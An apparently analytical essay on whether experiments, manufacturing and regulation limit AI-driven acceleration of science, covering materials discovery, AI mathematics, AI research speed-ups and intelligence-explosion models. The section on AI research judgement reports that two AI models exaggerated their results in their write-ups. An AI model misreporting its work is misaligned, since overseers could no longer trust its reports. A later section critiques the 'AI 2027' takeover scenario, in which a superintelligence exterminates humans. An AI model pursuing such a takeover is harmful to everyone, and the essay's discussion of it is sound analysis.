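An airliner can fly for years before regulators allow it to carry passengers. Boeing announced the 777X, a large twin-engine airliner, in 2013 and first flew it in January 2020, when it had originally planned to start deliveries. At the end of October 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration had still not given Boeing permission to complete the certification flights, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reports that certification is heading for another delay. Even a variant of an older aircraft can take years to certify. Boeing launched the 737 MAX 10 in 2017, and its chief executive was still promising certification in September 2026, according to *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says* (Vasile, 2026).

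Some of these delays come from engineering problems rather than slow regulators. The 777X has had cracks in parts that hold the engines in place, and *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, a German report, attributes one delay to its engines, which were still waiting for approval. Better design might have prevented some of these faults or revealed them before the aircraft flew.

The regulator also has good reason to be cautious. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds. After that, the regulator was less willing to accept the company's own analysis. A superintelligence might produce far better analysis, but regulators would also be reluctant to accept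 it until they had evidence that they could trust it.

Certification can also take a lot of cognitive labour. The American company NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of work on its application to certify a small nuclear reactor. It applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. Most of that work was calculations and documents, which AI could plausibly produce much faster, and the regulator could use AI in its review. But certification did not make the reactor cheap to build, and in November 2023 NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project because the expected price of the electricity had risen.

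### Where computers have replaced tests

Engineers already use computation in place of many physical tests. In the late 1970s, Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner. For the 787, about 25 years later, it tested 11. By then, computers could predict airflow around a wing well enough for engineers to discard most of the bad designs before making a model.

The equations for airflow date from the 19th century, but no computer can follow every small swirl around a whole aircraft. Engineers therefore use approximations for turbulence, adjusted to fit decades of data from wind tunnels and flights. These work well for an airliner in normal cruise but are less reliable near a stall, when the air separates from the wing, so manufacturers still test stall behavior in flight.

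Chip designers rely on simulation even more. Fixing a mistake in a finished chip can take months and cost many millions of dollars, so they check the design on computers before sending it to the factory. They can do this because a chip's digital logic follows exact rules and the factory provides models of its transistors, fitted to measurements of real ones. In 1994, Intel discovered that its Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong, and replacing the chips cost $475 million. The industry then made more use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. Even so, in a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a working product from the first manufacturing run. Some failures come from mistakes in the logic, and others from effects such as heat and electrical noise that are harder to simulate.

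Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. The United States stopped exploding them in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Since then, its laboratories have vouched for the weapons every year using supercomputers, tests of non-nuclear parts and small experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. But they have mostly maintained and refurbished designs that earlier explosions had shown to work.

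In all three fields, engineers know the governing equations and have a lot of data from past tests. They need the equations to predict how an untried design will behave, and the data to correct the approximations that make the equations solvable. The predictions are most reliable when the new design resembles ones already tested.

Even experts' simulations can be wrong when a design hasn't been tested under the conditions it will face. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps maintain American nuclear weapons, built a giant laser to make hydrogen fuse in a tiny capsule. Its simulations suggested that by 2012 the fusion would give off more energy than the laser delivered. Its scientists knew the basic physics and had some of the world's fastest computers, but they had never tested a capsule under quite those conditions, and the first capsules fell far short. The laboratory succeeded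 in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments, better capsules and corrections to the simulations.

This limit applies only to today's simulations. A superintelligence might find better approximations and so need less data to correct them. But nobody has governing equations for a whole patient, which is one reason computation has replaced far fewer tests in medicine than in engineering.

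### Predicting a material

Materials science is between these extremes. The physicist Paul Dirac observed in 1929 that the equations of quantum mechanics, which govern how atoms bind, were in principle enough to explain all of chemistry but much too complicated to solve. Researchers now use an approximation called density functional theory, which can estimate the energy of a simple crystal within hours. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds.

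In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were predicted to be stable. Until then, researchers had known of about 48,000 stable crystals. GNoME proposed candidates and estimated their energies. Researchers checked the promising ones with density functional theory and used the results to train the system further. This process skipped the "make" step of the design-make-test loop, so it could run at the speed of computers. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures in laboratories, which is good evidence that many of the predictions were sound.

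The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list of predicted compounds in 2024 and found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that would be impractical in products. This doesn't show that the calculations were wrong, because GNoME was searching for stable materials, and most stable materials aren't useful.

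### Making it

A prediction that a material is stable also doesn't include a recipe for making it. To make a new ceramic, a chemist has to choose the starting powders, the temperature and the heating time, and the ingredients may form a different compound. On the same day as GNoME, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The A-Lab took recipes from software trained on published papers, mixed and heated the powders, and used X-rays to identify the result. If a recipe failed, the software tried to improve it. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

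Critics including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound in which two elements share the same positions at random. The predicted crystal had the same elements in an ordered arrangement, and the automated analysis could not distinguish the two. The A-Lab's leaders replied that they had mainly wanted to show that a robot could do this kind of work without help, which it did. But fast experiments are of little use if the laboratory misidentifies the results, and in this case human experts interpreted the X-ray patterns better than the software.

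A year later, a study seemed to show that AI was already transforming a company's research, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later said it had no confidence in the data or the results. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a company that had given an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists, team by team in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and prototypes of products using the materials reportedly rose by 17%. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely. In its May 2025 statement, MIT also asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that the author was no longer at the university.

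The experiment's reported results no longer count as evidence for either side. The overall effect was large, as optimists would expect, but the gain shrank between the discovery of materials and the product prototypes, which fits the bottleneck view. No comparable experiment has replaced it, so we don't know how much AI helps an ordinary industrial laboratory get from an idea to a prototype.

### Robots in the laboratory

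Later self-driving laboratories have produced better evidence, mostly by improving a material for a particular job instead of adding to a list of compounds. In July 2025, a team at North Carolina State University described a system for making quantum dots, tiny crystals that give off coloured light. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measured the product. The new one changed the mixture continuously as it flowed through a tube and measured it every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time, although the reaction went no faster. This worked because quantum dots form quickly in a liquid and light reveals their properties at once. The method wouldn't work for a metal part that has to survive years of vibration.

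In September 2025, researchers at MIT reported results from CRESt, a system that combines AI models, the scientific literature and laboratory robots. Over three months, it explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrical tests in search of a better catalyst for a type of fuel cell. The best mixture contained eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium, an expensive metal. A manufacturer would care about that improvement. The experiments mattered as much as the software, because nobody could have calculated the performance of an eight-element catalyst from first principles.

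Self-driving laboratories also work outside materials science. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost had fallen 40% below the best earlier result. Even with GPT-5 designing experiments, the search took thousands of reactions per round because the model couldn't predict the best mixture.

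These projects increased the number of experiments (E in the formula for research output) as well as the amount of thinking, so they are a poor test of what intelligence can do alone. But they are good evidence against the assumption that AI will be limited to today's laboratories. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the leaders of the GNoME project, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In 2025, Cubuk co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million to build laboratories where AI can run its own experiments.

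Robots can't speed up every test, though. The US Department of Energy wants fuel cells for lorries to last 25,000 hours, or almost three years of continuous running. Engineers can shorten the test by making conditions harsher, such as by adding heat or switching the cell on and off frequently, but they then need evidence that a harsh month damages the cell in the same way as three ordinary years. Earlier cells may provide that evidence for a familiar design, but a completely new kind of catalyst could fail in a way that appears only with time.

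### Manufacturing it

After a laboratory has made a few grams of a useful material, a company still has to produce tonnes of it at the same quality and at a price customers will pay. The US government estimated in 2011 that new materials took 10 to 20 years to get from first research to use in products, and started a programme to halve that time.

The superconductor YBCO, for example, carries electricity without resistance at temperatures that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. Physicists discovered this in 1987 and could make small samples almost immediately. But YBCO is a brittle ceramic, and current passes well between its crystal grains only if they line up almost perfectly. Companies took roughly 20 years to learn how to deposit it in thin, well-aligned layers on long metal tapes. They spent part of that time working out the method, which a better reasoner could have done sooner, and the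 rest building machines and finding out why a process that worked for a few centimetres failed over a kilometre. Even then, the tape was so expensive that few customers bought it until companies trying to build fusion reactors began ordering large amounts, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand their factories.

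## What has happened in fields that need no physical tests?

If experiments, factories and trials hold progress back, AI should make the most difference in fields that can do without them. Mathematics is the clearest case, because it needs no specimens or patients, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. AI research lies between mathematics and medicine, because its experiments need a great deal of computing power but no laboratory. AI did far more of the thinking in mathematics and AI research in 2026 than ever before, so we can see whether they sped up as the objection predicts.

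### Mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that, according to the equations, a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. As many as 10,000 agents took part, as DeBardeleben notes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). If they all worked for the full 88 hours of the effort, they did as much work as one agent would do in a century.

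In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. That is half of another million-dollar prize problem. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

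In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Others have since verified the proof independently (Williams, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, 2026).

Less famous results give a better idea of the cost. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model solved ten open problems in the summer of 2026 using about $2,000 of computing in total. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean.

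OpenAI later gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published the output as 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, about 90% of the problems remained unsolved.

Many, but not all, of these proofs came with formal versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign, so such an error can remain only in an argument that nobody has fully formalized. People still have to check those arguments themselves, which is slow.

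A contest to find the largest possible networks within set limits gives a rare year-by-year count of progress. If each point can have at most three connections, and any point must be reachable from any other in at most two steps, the largest possible network has ten points. For most larger limits, nobody knows the maximum, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest network found so far for each of 126 combinations of the two limits. A computer can check a new record by counting steps. DeBardeleben found that the table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the 126 combinations, far more than in earlier years.

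At least 112 of the 192 records must have beaten a record set earlier the same year, so many of them may be small improvements. The log is also incomplete for earlier years, and it doesn't show that AI caused the rise. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and the task is ideal for AI because a program can propose a network, test it and try again without waiting for anyone.

These results are what the objection would lead us to expect in fields where ideas are easy to check. They also show that intelligence can be the bottleneck. Proving the Riemann hypothesis required an argument that people had failed to find for 167 years, but no new instrument or experimental data. Unlike the Soviet mathematicians who arrived in the 1990s, AI didn't have to compete for university posts.

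It is harder to say how much faster mathematics as a whole now advances. Duraisamy thought a tenfold speed-up plausible, but counting manuscripts can't confirm it, because one good theorem can matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions by July 2026 as highly significant in some cases, but stresses that results differ greatly in importance. Mathematicians also have to read and understand new results before they can build on them, unless AI does the building too.

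### What becomes scarce when thinking is cheap

DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos, now a national laboratory, and asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that someone can do on a computer. The answer is a "scarcity inversion", in which ideas, software and analysis become abundant and four other things become scarce:

- selection, or deciding which questions and candidates deserve more attention
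- physical access, or getting to run the experiment or make the observation
- validation, or working out which claims the evidence supports
- institutional choice, or deciding whether to act on a claim and who answers for the decision.

In an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. Researchers pick six to make but have enough instrument time to measure only two. They then have to connect the measurements to records of how they calibrated the instruments and processed the samples. The head of the project may have to choose between the candidate they would learn most from and the one that an urgent mission needs.

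DeBardeleben accepts, up to a point, the objection that abundant reasoning should make selection and validation easy too, since both are kinds of reasoning. The remaining limit, in this view, is that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made or give a model the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

This reply is right about measurements, but it removes much of the original list of limits. If AI can do all the reasoning in selection and validation, the limit that remains in them is mostly a shortage of measurements, which is a lack of physical access. In mathematics, which needs no measurements, OpenAI's agents used Lean to check their own work as they went. Institutional choice is a different kind of limit, because people could decide to delegate more of it to AI. DeBardeleben argues that they shouldn't do so lightly, since an institution can suffer for misusing its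 authority and today's AI agents can't.

For now, selection is also hard for AI. DeBardeleben describes a system by Pal and colleagues that generated hypotheses by connecting concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it still found new links, but new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. In another study, methods for ranking hypotheses were far from reliable, even on hypotheses that scientists had already published. A laboratory that trusted such rankings might fill its schedule with experiments that all rest on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben therefore suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

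### AI research as an intermediate case

In a typical AI experiment, a researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, trains a small model with and without the change, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher tries it on larger models, which can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. AI companies have a strong incentive to use their own models for this work, and they have begun to publish how much they use them.

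In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, the company's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

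OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents worked for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organization. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as summarized by The Rundown AI, reports that by October agents could complete without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

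All of these figures measure activity. To find out whether models were improving faster, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI assistance alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

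Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, which may be where AI improves fastest.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This would count against the objection, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

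Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model's documentation lists Google DeepMind's warning levels for automated and accelerated AI research as "not reached".

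But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published in late November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The report is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but both could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep its usual pace. The report would then show no acceleration even though progress would have slowed without AI.

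### How code can grow 45-fold while progress doubles

Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the researcher can spend the whole day planning and interpreting, and finish twice as many projects. Those projects need only twice as much code. If the researcher produces 45 times as much, most of it must be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

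Some of this additional code is useful, such as a program that double-checks an experiment or displays its results more clearly. But the additional code is usually worth less per line than the code people wrote when coding took more work. AI-written programs can also be longer than human-written ones that do the same job. And a company's code includes code for its products as well as for its research.

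Progress can speed up far less than code output grows, even if every line is worth writing. Suppose a researcher's output is the square root of code times other work, which means the two combine with an elasticity of one and equal weights. Then 45 times as much code, with other work unchanged, raises that output by a factor of √45, or 6.7. If researchers' output combines with computing power in the same way, and computing power grows no faster than usual, progress speeds up by a factor of √6.7, or 2.6, which is within METR's confidence interval. The weights and elasticities are guesses, so the calculation shows only that such a gap is possible.

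In its September report, OpenAI expected that as AI takes over some tasks, the ones it does worst will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power might become one too. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

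AI did ease some small bottlenecks. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. In the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. That trade would make sense if agents made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. However, an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence.

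### Can thinking replace computing power?

How far AI can speed up its own field depends on whether better researchers, or more of them, could manage with fewer experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its strongest class of models to more secure systems, after signs that these models might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for experiments on those models fell by 59%, but other experiments used about 85% of the computing power this freed. Researchers evidently had plenty of other ideas to try, which suggests that computing power was scarce, though it doesn't show that those ideas were as good.

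Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should respond to such a change by using far more of it per employee. In their first model, this gives

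ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research computing power, H is the number of staff, w is their pay, r is the price of computing power and σ is the elasticity. Their estimate of σ was 2.58. This means that if computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, companies use about 380 times as much per person. On this estimate, computing power and researchers replace each other easily.

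Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, since a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The largest models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as computing power got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as if they had no alternative. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

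If the formula for research output uses equal weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises output about 35-fold when the elasticity is 2.58 and not at all when it is zero.

The data aren't enough to tell which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu knew how OpenAI split its computing power between research and training in 2024, and assumed the same split for every company in every year. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second model's estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

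Later work has not resolved the conflict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and proposes an experiment in which companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research complement each other, but leaves the role of computing power for experiments to future research.

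METR's result provides a rough check. With equal weights, even unlimited thinking could raise output 1.7-fold only if the elasticity were at least about 0.43. So if AI really raised output that much at Anthropic, an elasticity near zero looks unlikely. But AI can also help a company get more out of its computing power, which counts as more experiments rather than more thinking. For example, Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

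Better judgement could matter here too. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from experiments one-thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their second model but treat it as fixed. An AI that was much better than people at extrapolating from small models would loosen the limit on experiments without new chips.

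### Did AI have the judgement to use its experiments?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so they were not inventing it.

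*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors judged the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

These tests suggest that good research judgement was still scarce. Code cost almost nothing to produce and the models had a budget for experiments, but they were poor at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The shortage was in the quality of thinking rather than the amount, so the tests don't support the view that intelligence no longer matters.

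The Epoch AI test may be somewhat unfair to the models, because it compares a single attempt by an AI with a human idea that worked, probably after many people had tried others that failed. The shortage may also not last. People at OpenAI complained to the company about agents' poor judgement and "AI slop", and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for the next major version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

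### Why medicine can't simply follow

In Scannell and Bosley's terms, a formal proof check has perfect predictive validity, because every proof that passes is correct. Under their simple model of choosing the best candidate, going from 100 candidates to a million improves the pick by 2.35 standard deviations with a perfect test, but by only 0.71 with a test whose correlation with the true outcome is 0.3. Ten thousand agents can therefore be very useful in mathematics, where a computer can reject every wrong answer, and much less useful for a disease where the only test is a mouse model that predicts human results poorly.

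AI research has imperfect tests too, but a small language model resembles a large one more closely than a mouse resembles a patient. The small model is trained on the same kind of text by the same method, and researchers can get results within hours. If a result doesn't hold for larger models, they can find out by training one, while a drug company has to run a trial that may take years.

Being able to check answers quickly also helps developers make AI good at a subject. They can give a model millions of mathematical problems and reward it whenever a computer confirms the answer. They can't do this for whether a drug will prevent strokes, because each answer requires a clinical trial. A model that proves famous theorems may therefore be much worse at judging which protein a drug should target, and we can infer little from its record in mathematics about how much worse.

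Some skills will carry over to medicine, including programming, statistics and the ability to find errors in an argument. If AI also gets better at improving AI, it could bring far more intelligence to medicine than any system has so far. But physical tests would still take time. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof, while rentosertib's Phase III trial takes 52 weeks per patient.

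## What does the objection change in arguments about superintelligence?

How much the objection weakens an argument about superintelligence depends on how much physical work the predicted outcome would require. Slow drug trials, for example, matter a great deal to the hope that AI will cure diseases, but hardly at all to the fear that it will create a computer virus. The prediction that AI will rapidly improve AI requires the least physical work.

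### AI that improves AI

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The main physical input is computing power. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, and improvements added after training contributed roughly another factor of three. Together, these were equivalent to a 40-fold increase in computing power every year. The algorithms and post-training improvements alone would have amounted to a ninefold increase, if researchers could have found them without more computing power for experiments.

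In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss whether AI could keep improving itself without new chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long and progress keeps speeding up, but if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long and progress slows down.

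A shortage of experiments can change this result. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments, and the number of experiments stays fixed. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies output by only 1.41. With r at 2, each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress is steady rather than explosive.

The number of experiments might not stay fixed, because an algorithm that lets models train with less compute also lets researchers run experiments with less compute. But small experiments can mislead. Tillman and Davidson discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI that could run only small tests might have discarded the transformer.

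MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on estimates that put r above 1 for several kinds of software. Each estimate covers an area much narrower than AI research as a whole, and the two for machine learning span only ten and four years. AI companies have far better data on this, and the podcast argues for publishing it.

An AI that improves itself inside a data centre might remain mediocre at biology for lack of data. Davidson doesn't expect this to stop an intelligence explosion. That seems reasonable, since the feedback loop needs only skill at AI research. AI could improve very quickly while medicine improved slowly.

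Once better software was no longer enough, AI would need more chips to keep improving. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. AI self-improvement would be slower and easier to govern if it had to wait for such factories than if it needed only better software.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow. They think people and institutions would hardly speed up at all, and so would have much less time to respond to each new development. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

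People who raise the "nerd's fallacy" objection usually say that slow institutions hold technology back. MacAskill and Moorhouse think slow institutions are also a danger, because laws and treaties would fall behind new technology. Both views can be right about different technologies, since approval rules delay a new drug by years but delay a new military drone much less.

The estimated 500-fold gap between the growth of AI and human cognitive labour overstates AI's advantage, because the AI figure includes gains from better hardware and software, while the human figure counts only researchers and leaves out the better computers they get every year. AI's growth also might not last, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. But these doubts are about how fast cognitive labour will grow, and people who raise the objection usually accept that it will grow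 quickly.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a doubt closer to the objection. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. A new method changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them, and those steps happen at human speed. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found early support for this in Denmark. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed pay and hours by less than 1% in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to AI.

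The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. MacAskill and Moorhouse define technological progress as new inventions and discoveries, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how people use them. The world could invent a century's worth of technology in ten years and then take another 40 years to adopt it. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, because power companies had to run wires to every house, while anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day it comes out.

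### Could robots multiply the laboratories?

The optimists' best reply is that AI could direct robots to build more laboratories and factories, including factories that make robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this the "industrial explosion" in a 2025 essay of that name. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that, with today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

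What would this do to the forecast? By the earlier estimate for the American economy, a century of progress takes about 3,900 years' worth of research at today's rate. Suppose this applies to the physical part of research too, and physical capacity doubles every D years. The time needed to do W years' worth of today's physical work is then:

t = D × log2(1 + W × ln 2 / D)

The table shows how many years a century of progress would take. The last two columns apply if better thinking makes most of the physical work unnecessary.

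| Physical capacity doubles every | All of the physical work needed | A tenth needed | A hundredth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 years | 21 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 years | 45 | 29 | 13 |

If the doubling time is one year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of less than ten years requires only a modest contribution from better thinking. If it is two years, thinking has to replace well over 90% of the physical work, and if it is five years, even replacing 99% isn't enough. The count also starts only once robots can build more of themselves. And more laboratories can run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any experiment that has to wait for the previous one.

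Doubling output in one year is fast but not absurd. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. But they did this partly by taking over car plants and workers from other industries, and total American industrial output only roughly doubled over the same period.

We can also estimate the doubling time from the value of what an economy has already built. A rich country's buildings, machines and roads are worth about three years of its output. If a fully automated economy had the same ratio and put half of its output into expanding, then ignoring wear, it would double in about four years. To double in one year, each dollar's worth of equipment would have to produce about four times as much. Robots don't need houses or shops and can work at night, so part of that increase is plausible. One to four years therefore seems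 a reasonable guess for the doubling time once robots have replaced human workers, though one year would require nearly everything to go well.

### Dangers with and without new technology

Some predictions of disaster also depend on rapid construction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticizes one from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a superintelligence spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it kills almost all the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in its way. If the number of robots and factories took four years to double, an AI would depend on people for much longer than the scenario allows.

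A biological weapon would face fewer delays than a medicine. Much of the time a drug spends in trials goes to showing that it helps patients and doesn't harm them. An attacker doesn't have to show that or get a regulator's approval. Making such a weapon is still physical work that can go wrong. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. It turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

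Attacks on computers may need no new equipment. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early December, after advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, American security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption.

With encryption, the bottlenecks hurt the defenders. Someone who finds a way to break a code can use it the same day, but banks, hospitals and governments have to replace the old encryption in millions of devices. The US government had earlier given itself until 2035 to finish replacing it. A sceptic who thinks institutions are slow should also expect this replacement to take a long time.

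### How much can intelligence do with few resources?

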